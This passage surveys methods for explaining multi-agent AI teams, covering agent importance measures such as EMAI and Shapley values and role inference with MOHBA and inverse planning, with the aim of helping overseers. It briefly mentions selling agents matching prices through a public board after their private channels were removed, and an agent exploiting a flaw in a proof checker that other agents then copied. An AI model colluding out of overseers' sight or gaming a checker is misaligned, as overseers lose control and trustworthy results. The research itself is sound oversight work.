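StateMask comes closer, because the partner keeps playing while the mask changes the first agent's actions. With only two doors, changing an action always means choosing the other door. This lowers the score from 1 to 0 if the agents share a coin, but leaves the average at 1/2 if they use separate coins. If the partner copies the first agent, the score stays at 1 because the partner switches doors too.

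| Result for the first agent | Shared coin | Separate coins | Partner copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency of the coin it sees | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS score, value function without the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIGHLIGHTS score, value function with the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in average score when StateMask switches its door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, so these results alone can't distinguish an agent that leads its partner from one whose choices have no connection with its partner's. EDGE would not help if the observer gave it only the first agent's record. When the agents share a coin or one copies the other, the team scores 1 in every round, so there is no variation in reward to predict. With separate coins the reward varies, but the first agent's choice of door doesn't help predict it.

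### Current work on single agents and teams

Research on explaining reinforcement learning now includes many other methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and finds no agreed way to classify them. He sorts them by whether they explain an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. The survey mentions multi-agent learning as an extension of the basic problem, but none of its three main categories is a team's joint strategy.

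Many of the papers try to make the policy itself readable, for example as a decision tree or a short list of rules. Saulières counts 54 works that train a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque one. Only the second approach helps an overseer who has to explain an agent that someone else trained. In the two-door example, this approach could produce the rule "A on heads, B on tails" for each agent, but the observer would still need to know that both saw the same coin.

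Researchers disagree about how well the step-level methods extend to teams. Cheng and colleagues argue that StateMask already covers teams, because one can train a separate mask for each agent. *MAGIC-MASK*, which presents a later method in which agents share information about masked states, lists among StateMask's weaknesses that it is not adapted to multi-agent settings. Chen and colleagues train the masks for all the agents together, since one agent's importance may depend on what the others do at the same time or later.

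In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) present PEIM, a framework designed for teams. It treats the agents as black boxes and displays the features and actions that most influenced each agent over its latest decisions. The researchers tested it on trained teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, and report that it helped them identify individual behaviour such as fleeing and choosing targets, and collective behaviour such as grouping together and focusing fire on one enemy.

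This improves on a map of a single frame, because a pattern that lasts several steps is less likely to be an accident. But several agents may fire at the same enemy because they are coordinating or because each has separately learned to attack the weakest enemy in range, and their displays could look much the same in both cases. One way to tell would be to make one agent attack a different enemy while keeping the enemies' strength and positions the same, and check whether its teammates switch targets too.

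## How can one measure which agents matter to the team's result?

An observer can measure an agent's importance by changing its actions and seeing how much the team's result changes. The measured importance depends on what the agent does instead, which of its teammates are working normally, and which result the observer measures. Researchers make these choices differently, so an agent may look essential in one study and useless in another.

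### Training a second team to find the important agents

Chen and colleagues' method, EMAI, replaces agents' actions with random ones and trains a second team to decide whose actions to randomise. A more obvious method would be to randomise one agent's action at one moment, play on to the end many times and average the results. But repeating this for every agent at every moment would take far too many games, and it would miss agents that matter only in combination.

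Each member of the original team gets a masking agent, which receives the same observation as that member. Like the mask in StateMask, it either keeps the member's action at each time-step or replaces it with a random one. If the member has a list of possible moves, the replacement is a random move from the list. If its action is a number between −1 and 1, the replacement is a random number in that range. The original policies stay fixed throughout. The masking agents learn to minimise:

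|J(π) − J(πᵐ)|

Here J(π) is the team's expected reward when it plays normally, and J(πᵐ) is its expected reward when the masking agents randomise some of the team's actions. StateMask requires its mask to replace a set share of actions, whereas EMAI adds a bonus at each time-step equal to a chosen weight β times the number of agents masked.

The masking agents learn to randomise the actions of as many team members as they can while keeping the reward close to its usual level. If they rarely mask an agent in a situation, that agent is important there. This gives every agent an importance score at every time-step.

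Chen and colleagues train all the masking agents jointly. With 27 agents, there are 2²⁷ (about 134 million) ways to choose whom to mask at each time-step. To avoid comparing them all, each masking agent learns one value for masking and another for not masking. A central critic combines these values into an estimate of the total reward, including the bonus. The critic's weights cannot be negative, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the estimated total. If each masking agent picks its higher-valued option, the joint choice therefore has the highest estimated total. Training reduces both the critic's prediction error and the gap between the reward with masking and the usual reward.

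### How well EMAI identifies important agents

Chen and colleagues measure fidelity with the relative reward difference, or RRD:

RRD = |Rₑ − Rₒ| / |Rᵣ − Rₒ|

Rₒ is the reward from normal play. Rₑ is the reward when, at each time-step, the agent that the explanation ranks highest acts at random and the others play normally. Rᵣ is the reward when an agent picked by chance acts at random instead. Suppose normal play earns 20, randomising the top-ranked agent lowers this to 8, and randomising an agent picked by chance lowers it to 14. The RRD is then (20 − 8)/(20 − 14), or 2. A value below 1 means that the explanation picked less important agents than chance would have.

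The researchers tested EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two games in which agents steer particles to landmarks. They ran 500 episodes for each experiment and compared EMAI with three other methods. One was StateMask, trained separately for each agent. The others used the agents' learned value estimates and the gradients of their outputs, so they required access to the agents' internals. EMAI had the highest RRD on every task, by 11% to 118%. In the largest task, where 27 agents fought 30 enemies, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it, little or no better than picking agents at random.

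This test favours EMAI, because the RRD randomises actions in the same way as EMAI's training. That could explain some of its lead over the methods based on values and gradients, but not its lead over StateMask, which also trains with random actions. The RRD also treats a rise in reward the same as a fall. If an agent was harming the team, randomising its actions could raise the reward, and an explanation that picked out that agent as important would still score well.

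In the first of two further experiments, Chen and colleagues simulated an attack by adding noise to the observations of the agent that each method ranked highest. In the 27-agent battle, the reward fell by 1.41 with EMAI's ranking and by 0.35 to 0.48 with the other methods' rankings. In a football counter-attack, it fell by 4.45 with EMAI and by 3.16 to 3.45 with the others. These results are better evidence than the RRD that the agents EMAI ranks highest matter under more than one kind of disturbance.

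In the second experiment, the researchers tried to improve the team by recording what important agents did in high-reward games. When the top-ranked agent later faced a similar observation but chose a different action, they replaced that action with the recorded one. In the football counter-attack, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI, compared with 0.07 for the best of the other methods. In one of the particle games the gain was 0.72, with a standard deviation of 1.11, so the benefit there is much less certain.

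EMAI's choices also seem sensible in replays. In the football counter-attack, it first picked out the player carrying the ball a long way, then a teammate running to receive the pass, and finally the scorer. In the 27-agent battle, it picked out agents on the flanks, which were spreading out to half-surround the enemy. The battle is more informative because football viewers would watch the ball anyway, whereas all 27 units were the same type and it was not obvious which ones mattered.

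The researchers showed 36 people replays marked by the different methods. Of these people, 75% said EMAI's explanations matched intuition better, and 58% found EMAI helpful for spotting flaws in the strategy. As with saliency maps, matching intuition does not establish that an explanation is faithful, since a method that only marked the player with the ball might also do well in such a study.

*MAGIC-MASK* reports a larger effect than EMAI in the other football task, where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. Over three runs, randomising actions at the moments its method marked as critical lowered the reward by an average of 3.25, compared with 2.00 for EMAI. In Connect 4, Pong, the card game Doudizhu and a driving game, the reward fell by 15.0–16.2%, compared with 11.6–12.4% for StateMask. *MAGIC-MASK* describes these as the smallest drops, but its table shows that they are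 the largest, and the paper defines larger drops as a sign of better explanations.

It is hard to draw conclusions about existing teams from these figures. MAGIC-MASK trains the mask together with the agents' policies, so an overseer cannot apply it to a team that someone else has already trained. The four-game comparison also used separately trained agents for each method, and MAGIC-MASK's agents played better to begin with, scoring 22.5 in Pong against 19.8 for StateMask's. The drops may therefore reflect differences between the agents as well as between the explanations.

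MAGIC-MASK also finds important moments, not important agents. Its agents share which states they have already tested with random actions, so that the others can test different ones. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so there is no team result to attribute to them. Sharing still helped the search there, since reward dropped by 15.1% with it and 13.5% without it.

### Agents that can replace each other

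Suppose a team of three agents scores 1 if agent 1 acts and at least one of agents 2 and 3 also acts, and 0 otherwise. For example, agent 1 might be carrying a package through a gate that either of the other two can open.

The simplest measure of importance is leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time and records the fall in the team's score. Removing agent 1 lowers the score by 1. Removing only agent 2 or only agent 3 doesn't lower it, because the other can still open the gate. The importance scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0. These values are correct for removing any one agent, but they don't imply that agents 2 and 3 can both be removed, since the team would fail with no agent to open the gate.

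The Shapley value deals with this by considering smaller teams as well. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a shared payoff. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time and crediting each agent with the increase in the score when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For three agents there are six orders:

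| Order of arrival | Agent whose arrival raises the score to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 gets the credit in four orders out of six, and each of the others gets it in one. Their Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set of agents has already arrived:

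φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of agents that does not include agent *i*. Each such set is called a coalition. Its score is v(S), its size is |S|, and the full team has *n* agents. Agent 2 improves only one coalition, the one containing just agent 1. It raises that coalition's score by 1, and the coalition's weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

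*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The values add up to the full team's payoff, agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal values, and an agent that never changes the result gets zero. If two games are added together, each agent's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games. Leave-one-out scores lack the first property. If two agents must both act for the team to score 1, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so their leave-one-out scores add up to 2.

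EMAI could give yet another result for the gate-openers. Suppose a random action never does an agent's job, and the masking agents receive the team's score plus 0.1 for every agent they mask. Masking nobody earns 1. Masking only agent 2 or only agent 3 earns 1.1, because the other still opens the gate. Masking both earns 0.2, and masking all three earns 0.3. A perfectly trained masking team would therefore mask exactly one gate-opener, and EMAI would rate the other as important. Which one was masked would depend on chance during training.

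The masking agents could treat the pair equally by masking each one independently with the same probability p. Their expected total would then be 1 − p² + 0.2p, which reaches a maximum of only 1.01, at p = 0.1, so the training objective favours the unequal solution.

EMAI's critic may also have trouble learning this case. Masking agent 2 raises the total when agent 3 is working and lowers it when agent 3 is acting at random. A critic with non-negative weights cannot represent both effects in the same situation, so it has to approximate. Chen and colleagues say that other ways of combining the values could replace this one.

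The RRD would not show that the gate-openers are interchangeable either. The masking team never masks agent 1 or the gate-opener it relies on, so these two tie for first place, and the RRD randomises only one of them. If that is agent 1, the RRD is 3. If it is the gate-opener, the RRD is 0, because the other gate-opener still opens the gate. To detect that the gate-openers are interchangeable, an observer has to randomise each one alone and then both together.

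Which of these answers is most useful depends on the purpose. An overseer who wants to save money by removing one agent needs the leave-one-out score, while one who wants to know what could go wrong needs to know that the team fails if both gate-openers fail. Shapley values of 1/6 show that each gate-opener contributes something, but they don't show why. A team with no interchangeable members could have the same values if, for example, each agent independently earned its own share of the score.

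### The cost of considering every coalition

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every coalition. A team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so the 27-agent StarCraft team has 134,217,728. Playing 500 games for each coalition would mean more than 67 billion games.

Heuillet and colleagues therefore use random sampling. They draw a coalition at random, play one game with the agent being measured and one without it, and record the difference in reward. They repeat this M times for each agent and average the differences. For n agents, this takes 2Mn games, or 54,000 for 27 agents when M is 1,000. Even with five agents in a fairly simple game, 1,000 samples took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

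They tested the estimates on a game in which three predators chase a faster prey. Even when the predators had the same speed and training, some caught the prey more often than others, and those with more catches had higher Shapley values. When the predators had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster ones had higher values. The sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average with equal speeds. With unequal speeds, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose exact value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it.

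The Shapley values' agreement with the number of catches gives the method only limited support, because counting catches would have taken much less computation. Shapley values would be more useful for measuring the contribution of a predator that drives the prey towards its teammates without catching it, but this experiment did not isolate such a case.

The second game gives better evidence because the analysis led to a prediction that the researchers could check. Six agents harvested apples on a small map and had to avoid stripping the trees, which would stop more apples from growing. Five agents had similar Shapley values and one, Agent 5, had a value near zero. The researchers watched the games and saw Agent 5 wander without harvesting and sometimes hit the edge of the map. They then removed it, and the team's reward stayed at about 450, as predicted.

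Sampling is less useful if leave-one-out would give nearly the same ranking. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with Shapley values on language-model teams doing crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like game, office work, document research and programming. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.4. The average rank correlation between the two methods was 0.66–0.82, depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Leave-one-out used about a twelfth to a half as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

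The rankings agreed more closely when one agent was essential. In the programming team, for instance, only the Coder could edit the program, so any coalition without it was almost worthless. The rankings disagreed most in the office team, where the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.10–0.50. Two agents in that team had the same job of looking up customers and sending emails, so the second added nothing to the full team. This is a realistic case of the problem with the two gate-openers.

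### Limits on who can work together

The Shapley value treats every coalition as possible, but agents may be unable to cooperate if they cannot communicate. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) describes a variant, the Myerson value, based on Roger Myerson's idea that players who are not connected in a network should not be allowed to cooperate. It divides each coalition into connected groups, adds up what the groups can achieve separately, and applies the Shapley formula to these totals.

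Suppose agent 1 in the gate example can communicate with agent 2, and agent 2 with agent 3, but agents 1 and 3 have no direct link. Without agent 2, agents 1 and 3 are two separate groups that each score 0. Agent 3 can no longer replace agent 2, so the Myerson values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If agents 2 and 3 both had direct links to agent 1, the Myerson values would be the same as the Shapley values.

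Lu and colleagues calculated Myerson values from the communication links in their language-model teams, and Owen values, which assume that agents join in predefined groups. Both produced rankings similar to those from Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.76–1.0 among the three. This is partly because many of the teams let every agent communicate with every other, which makes Myerson and Shapley values identical by definition.

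An observer needs to choose the network's links carefully because the Myerson value depends on them. Anthropic's selling agents matched one another's prices through a public listings board after researchers had removed their private channels. A network of message links alone would show these agents as unconnected, so a Myerson value based on it would leave out their cooperation.

### What the agent does instead

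An observer usually can't remove an agent from a simulated game, because the program requires an action from every player. Heuillet and colleagues instead had the missing agent do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of another agent in the coalition. In the apple game, where the whole team earned about 450 reward units, Shapley values calculated with copied actions differed on average by 73.1 units from those calculated with inaction, but by only 20.5 from those calculated with random actions.

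Heuillet and colleagues explain that a substitute that keeps moving, whether its actions are random or copied, does damage. It can hit the edge of the map or strip a tree, which lowers the reward of nearly every coalition they sample. They therefore consider inaction the most faithful substitute when a game allows it. The same concern applies to EMAI and the RRD. A large fall in reward after randomisation may mean that the agent was doing something valuable, that random behaviour in its position is destructive, or that its teammates are responding badly to a situation they never met in training.

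In some settings, though, inaction is itself disruptive. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway causes more disruption than one that keeps driving. In football, a motionless defender might leave a larger gap than one who moves at random. The best substitute depends on the change the observer wants to study, such as a breakdown, an attack or the use of a cheaper model.

Lu and colleagues show that the measured importance of language-model agents depends strongly on whether one removes an agent or only changes its model. They studied centralised teams, in which an orchestrator hands out subtasks and writes the final answer. When they removed agents from such teams in the crafting game, most of the importance went to a few agents, mainly the orchestrator, because the team could hardly function without it. When they kept every agent but changed the model it ran on, importance was spread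 much more evenly. On a scale from 0, where one agent has all the importance, to 1, where all agents have equal importance, the score was 0.580 for removing agents and 0.929 for changing models. A team may therefore need an orchestrator even though several different models could fill the role equally well.

How much an agent matters also depends on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents that gives medical advice, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both diagnostic accuracy and the score on a test of medical ethics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement from any single replacement. Agents that ranked high for accuracy tended to rank low for ethics.

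The researchers then replaced the models of the specialist and two other agents, and the ethics score rose by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy. Removing three agents instead, also in order of their effect on ethics, lowered the score by 4.6 points. An importance ranking is therefore a poor guide to the effects of any change other than the one used to produce it.

### Measuring importance without rerunning the team

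Every method described so far needs many runs with altered actions, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need fewer runs. One is to ask a language model what would have happened if an agent had been absent. Lu and colleagues compared the models' answers with real runs of the crafting game. The answers were wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. In centralised teams, the models ranked the coalitions roughly correctly, but their estimates of how often each would succeed were far off.

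Another approach is to learn a model of the environment and the agents from past runs, then change the actions inside that model. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) fits a causal model, a set of equations that predict each variable from the variables that influence it. It uses the model to estimate how the result would have changed if an agent had acted at random, then calculates sampled Shapley values. It also produces a short summary in words that gives, for example, the percentage of the result due to each agent.

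Such a model can learn only from what is in the records. In the two-door example with a shared coin, the agents always choose the same door, so their records contain no evidence that a mismatch scores 0. The agents in Weinberg's tests were simple programs that picked the best-looking move most of the time, so their records probably contained more variety than those of a well-trained team.

The tests covered only four tasks, with two or three agents each and 90 episodes in total. The default causal model explained about 71% of the variation in what it predicted. Sampling coalitions had little purpose at this size, because two agents have four possible coalitions and three have eight, fewer than the 12 to 15 that Weinberg sampled.

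An agent's importance can be negative. In a predator–prey game, replacing one predator with a random agent raised the average result from 0 to 8.33, so the predator's usual behaviour was harming the team. For another task, the paper's text describes all three traffic-light agents as having a positive effect, but the table gives them negative values, meaning that random behaviour would have done better.

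MACIE also tries to measure what agents achieve in combination, with a quantity called the synergy index:

SI = [Y(all) − Σ Y(i)] / max[Y(all), Σ Y(i)]

Y(all) is the full team's result, and Y(i) is the result when only agent *i* behaves normally and the others act at random. A positive index is supposed to mean that the team achieves more than the sum of its members. In the two-door example with a shared coin, the full team scores 1. When only one agent acts normally, the team scores 1/2, because the agents match half the time by luck. The two individual scores add up to 1, so the index is 0, even though all the improvement over luck comes from the agents acting together. The formula would first need to subtract a fully random team's score from each result.

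Negative rewards cause a further problem. The two tasks with positive indices, 0.461 and 0.335, both had negative average results. When the average is negative, the printed formula gives a positive index only if the team does worse than the sum of its members, which is the opposite of what a positive index is supposed to mean. The figures may still be right if the code uses a different formula, but as they stand they are not reliable evidence of synergy.

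A second measure takes the loss from replacing a pair of agents together and subtracts the losses from replacing each one alone. Weinberg interprets a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. For the two gate-openers, replacing both costs 1 and replacing either one alone costs 0, so the result is 1, which counts as cooperation even though the agents are each other's backup. For the two agents that share a coin, replacing both costs 1/2 and replacing either alone also costs 1/2, so the result is −1/2, and their coordination counts as interference. The measure distinguishes the two cases, but its labels should be swapped.

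### Agents with different payoffs

Shapley values divide a single total, and EMAI compares the team's reward under two conditions, so both need one number that represents the result. A shared reward provides that number, which is why most of this research assumes a shared reward. Heuillet and colleagues state that their approach does not apply to competitive games. In their predator game, for example, the predators gain and the prey loses when the prey is caught, so these rewards would largely cancel out if everyone's were added together. Heuillet and colleagues calculated values for the predators only.

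An overseer can instead choose a result that the overseer cares about, whatever the agents themselves are trying to achieve. In the DeepMind run, where 100 agents competed to prove mathematical conjectures, counting accepted proofs would rank the agents very differently from counting honest proofs. The agent that discovered the flaw in the checker would probably rank high for accepted proofs, because other agents copied its trick, but it might have a large negative value for honest proofs.

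One can also keep the agents' payoffs separate and measure how each agent's actions affect each payoff. For three agents, this gives a table of nine importance scores instead of a list of three. If two of the agents were competing sellers and the third a buyer, the table might show that one seller's price cut lowers the other's profit and helps the buyer. The table shows who benefits from whom, but ranking the agents overall requires deciding how much each agent's payoff counts.

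*Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, AAAI 2025) explains agents' decisions in games where they have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. It does not divide a common payoff among the agents. The explanations account for competition, non-binding talk, and signals that agents send through their moves. The researchers tested the explanations with people on a version of the seven-player board game Diplomacy without messages, and on a three-player game based on the prisoner's dilemma in which players talk in ordinary language.

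### What a ranking leaves out

Agent importance can reveal things about a team that explanations of one agent's choices miss. The two-door example shows this if an observer makes one agent choose its door at random and records the fall in the average score:

| How the agents choose | Average score | Fall when the first agent acts at random | Fall when the second agent acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
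| Both follow a shared coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both alternate between doors from memory | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The second copies the first | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each follows its own coin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The importance scores now distinguish copying from both a shared coin and separate coins. But they are the same for a shared coin and alternation from memory, even though these strategies would fail in different circumstances. Hiding the coin would disrupt coordination only in the pair that shares it, while erasing the agents' memories would disrupt it only in the pair that alternates.

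The scores for copying are also easy to misread. The first agent has an importance of 0, yet it decides where both agents go. If door B became dangerous, an overseer who wanted to keep the pair away from it would need to change the first agent, even though it ranks last.

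## How can agents' roles be found from what they do?

In the copying version of the two-door example, the first agent has the role of leading the pair. A role describes what an agent does in relation to its teammates. Importance scores do not capture this, so finding roles requires other methods.

The word "role" has three meanings in this research. An agent's declared role is the label its designer gives it, such as "reviewer". Some researchers also use "role" for a variable, learned in training, that steers each agent towards a particular kind of behaviour. An agent's enacted role is the pattern an observer finds in what it did. All three can differ for the same agent. An overseer usually wants to know the enacted role, because the team's result depends on it, but often only the declared role is on record.

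### Roles learned during training

In ROMA, a method Tonghan Wang and colleagues published in 2020, a MARL team learns roles as part of its training. One network turns each agent's observation into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's role. A second network uses those numbers to set the weights of the network that chooses the agent's actions. Extra training goals make the role recognisable from the agent's behaviour and encourage agents to specialise.

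RODE (Wang et al., 2021) groups actions that have similar effects and makes each group a role. In a StarCraft battle, for example, attacks might form one role and movements another. A selector gives each agent a role for a few time-steps, during which the agent chooses only among that role's actions.

Neither ROMA nor RODE helps with a finished black-box team. If the developer trained the team in some other way, it has no role variable to read, and retraining the agents with either method would produce a different team. If the developer used one of these methods, an observer with black-box access cannot see the role variable inside the agents. Even the developer sees only a list of numbers or a set of permitted actions, and still has to watch what the agents do with it.

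### Finding patterns in recorded runs

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looks for patterns in recorded trajectories. Its method, MOHBA, needs the environment's states and the agents' actions, but not the rewards, the agents' policies or the ability to rerun the environment. The paper describes behaviours instead of roles, but a kind of behaviour that recurs in one agent may be a role that the agent enacts.

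MOHBA accounts for each trajectory with latent variables, which are quantities that nobody recorded but that a model infers because they help to explain the data. A joint variable, z, summarises how the whole team behaved in that run. Each agent *i* also has an individual variable, zᵢ, which depends partly on z. The agent's action then depends on the state s and on zᵢ. If the variables took only a few values, the probability of a combined action would be:

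P(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = Σ P(z) × P(z₁ | z) π₁(a₁ | s, z₁) × … × P(zₙ | z) πₙ(aₙ | s, zₙ)

The sum runs over all values of the joint and individual variables. MOHBA's variables are lists of continuous numbers, so the paper uses an integral instead.

The two-door example shows why the formula includes the joint variable z. We treat each round as a separate trajectory, with z equally likely to be heads or tails. Heads sets both individual variables to "go to A", and tails sets both to "go to B", which reproduces the pattern of the shared coin. Without z, the individual variables would be independent, and mismatches would be as likely as matches.

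To fit the model, the researchers train networks called encoders, which read a whole trajectory and estimate its variables, along with networks that predict the agents' actions from those variables. Training maximises:

E[Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ)] − β { E[Σ D(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ P(zᵢ | z))] + E[D(q(z | τ) ‖ P(z))] }

Here τ is the trajectory, q is an encoder's estimate, and E is an average over the recorded trajectories and the encoders' estimates. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how much the divergences count. The expression before β is higher when the model predicts the recorded actions well. The divergence for zᵢ is low when an agent's individual variable is close to what the joint variable predicts, which links the individual and joint levels. The divergence for z keeps the joint variable close to a distribution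 with several peaks, so similar runs tend to cluster.

In the simplest test, three agents started at the centre of a map and earned reward by reaching any of three equally distant hills. The researchers trained the team 50 times and saved 25,000 trajectories from all stages of training. Two of the fully trained teams earned similar rewards but went to different hills. The joint variable separated these two teams, and the individual variables showed that agent 1 behaved the same way in both teams while agents 0 and 2 behaved differently.

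In a second game, which needed closer coordination, two agents moved around a map with two circular regions, A and B. Both earned reward if they were both in A or if one was in each region, and nothing otherwise. Over 50 rounds of training, each agent learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B. These make four combinations, but MOHBA found only three main joint clusters, one for each combination that earned reward. Listing each agent's behaviours separately would not have revealed that the fourth combination, both agents going to B, was missing.

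Roles can also change. In one training run of this game, the team kept switching between two joint clusters. The individual variables showed that agent 0 had settled on one behaviour while agent 1 went back and forth. This locates the change in agent 1 but does not explain it.

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with a version without individual variables and with a standard sequence-prediction network. On the hills, MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for the version without individual variables and 4.8 for the standard network. In the coordination game, the errors were 2.4, 5.0 and 2.9. The individual variables therefore help to reconstruct what each agent did. There is little sign that they improve the grouping of whole-team runs, because MOHBA's joint clusters were hardly tighter than those of the version without them. The average distance from a cluster's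 mean trajectory was 0.17 for MOHBA and 0.18 for the other version on the hills, and 0.16 for both in the coordination game.

### Giving the clusters a meaning

Clusters come without labels, and the most direct way to interpret one is to draw its trajectories and look at them. This works well when the trajectories are lines leading to a hill. It is harder in another of the tests, where one agent controlled a simulated cheetah's back leg and another its front leg. For two runs, the back-leg variables were close together and the front-leg variables were far apart. When the researchers lined up the video frames by the cheetah's torso, the back leg moved similarly in both runs, while the front leg stayed much closer to the head in one of them. The variables had correctly indicated which leg moved differently, but this is one chosen comparison and doesn't measure how often they do so.

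The researchers also tested whether the joint variable could predict properties they had measured separately. They sorted the hill runs into five classes by how far apart the agents ended up, then trained a small network to predict the class from the joint variable alone. The network predicted the correct class for 54% of the runs held back for testing, compared with 20% for random guessing. For classes based on the team's total reward, the accuracy was 61%.

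They then used a form of Shapley value to find the point among the joint variables that mattered most for predicting each class, and drew the 20 runs nearest to it. As the distance between agents increased, the drawings showed agents that barely moved, agents that all went to one hill, agents that spread over two hills, and agents that covered all three. This method describes a cluster in readable terms, but only using properties that someone has already thought to measure.

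The last test used labels from people outside the project. OpenAI had published four versions of a team of two hiders and two seekers, saved at different stages of training, and labelled them "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each version, mixed the runs together and fitted MOHBA to them without the labels. The clusters matched the labels well, both for the whole team and for individual agents.

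This is good evidence that MOHBA can separate different versions of a team, but weaker evidence that it finds roles, because a seeker's cluster may reflect what its opponents were doing. Hiders build the forts and move the ramps out of reach, so a seeker's cluster labeled "fort building" contains runs in which the seeker faced hiders who built forts. The researchers suggest that the "fort building" and "ramp defense" clusters lie fairly close together because in both cases the seekers cannot easily find the hiders.

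An observer of one finished team also has less varied data than these researchers had. Their data for the hills came from 50 separately trained teams at many stages of training. A finished team might send the same agent to the same hill every time, which would produce only one cluster. That agent's role might be to always go right or to go to whichever hill its teammates leave free, and the observer can't tell which from the record until a teammate goes somewhere new.

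### Inferring who cooperates with whom

Planning works out which actions suit a goal. Inverse planning works backwards, from observed actions to the goals that would make them sensible. Michael Shum and colleagues applied it to groups in *Theory of Minds*, published in 2019. Their method considers possible team structures, such as two agents who plan together against a third, and predicts how each agent would act under each structure. It then applies Bayes' rule:

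P(T | moves) ∝ P(T) × P(moves | T)

T is a team structure and P(T) is its probability before anyone has moved. Structures that predicted the observed moves become more probable.

Suppose two hunters stand between a hare on the left, which either can catch alone, and a stag on the right, which is worth more but takes two to catch. If they are cooperating, each moves right with probability 0.9. If each is hunting for itself, each moves right with probability 0.3. An observer starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, then sees both hunters move right. The probability of this is 0.81 if they are cooperating and 0.09 if they are hunting separately, so the observer's probability that they are cooperating rises to 0.9. If both move right again, it rises to about 0.99.

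Shum and colleagues report that their method recovered team structures in spatial games from a few observations, and that its inferences closely matched people's judgements. MOHBA, by contrast, used thousands of runs. Another advantage of Shum and colleagues' method is that the observer already knows what each result means, because they specified the possible structures in advance.

For this to work, the observer has to know what the agents might want. If there were a second hare on the right, a hunter working alone might go right as often as a cooperating one. The moves would then be equally likely under both structures, and the probability of cooperation would stay at 0.5. The number of possible structures also grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents can divide into teams in 5 ways and ten agents in 115,975, before the observer considers which teams are competing. It is also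 fairly easy to say what a sensible move is in a hunting game, but much harder for language-model agents writing software together.

### Leader or timer

Two accounts of a team can predict exactly the same moves, as with copying and a shared coin. Suppose agent A moves at 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and agent B always moves one second later. A may be the leader, with B following it. Or neither may lead, and both may be following a timer, with A set to move every ten seconds and B a second after that. Even after a thousand runs, Bayes' rule would leave the probabilities of these two accounts unchanged, and MOHBA would have no basis for putting the runs in different clusters.

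Delaying A separates the accounts. Suppose the observer holds A back for four seconds when it is due to move at 30 seconds:

| | A moves at | B moves at |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30 | 31 |
| A delayed, B follows A | 34 | 35 |
| A delayed, both follow the timer | 34 | 31 |

The delay has to affect only A. Pausing the whole system would also stop the timer, so B would be late whether it follows A or the timer. B may also combine the two rules by waiting up to six seconds for A and then moving anyway. After a four-second delay, it would move at 35, just as it would if it only followed A. After an eight-second delay, it would move at 36, two seconds before A. An observer therefore needs to try delays of several lengths to find the rule.

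Sometimes the record already contains the necessary variation. If A once ran late because of a fault of its own, the observer can check whether B was late too. But a slow network could delay both agents even if both followed the timer, so the observer has to know why A was late.

### Declared and enacted roles in language-model teams

A language-model team usually has declared roles, which an observer can treat as hypotheses to test. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) spells out a team's organisation in unusual detail. Each strategy has an ordered list of conversation steps, a prompt that sets norms for the whole team, and a role prompt for each agent that applies at every step. Each step specifies which agents take part, for how many rounds and under what instructions, and whether the other agents receive a summary.

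To develop these strategies, one member of each team reads the transcripts of earlier attempts and proposes changes to the roles and steps, which the team then tries on training problems. The researchers keep the best strategies unchanged and use them on new problems.

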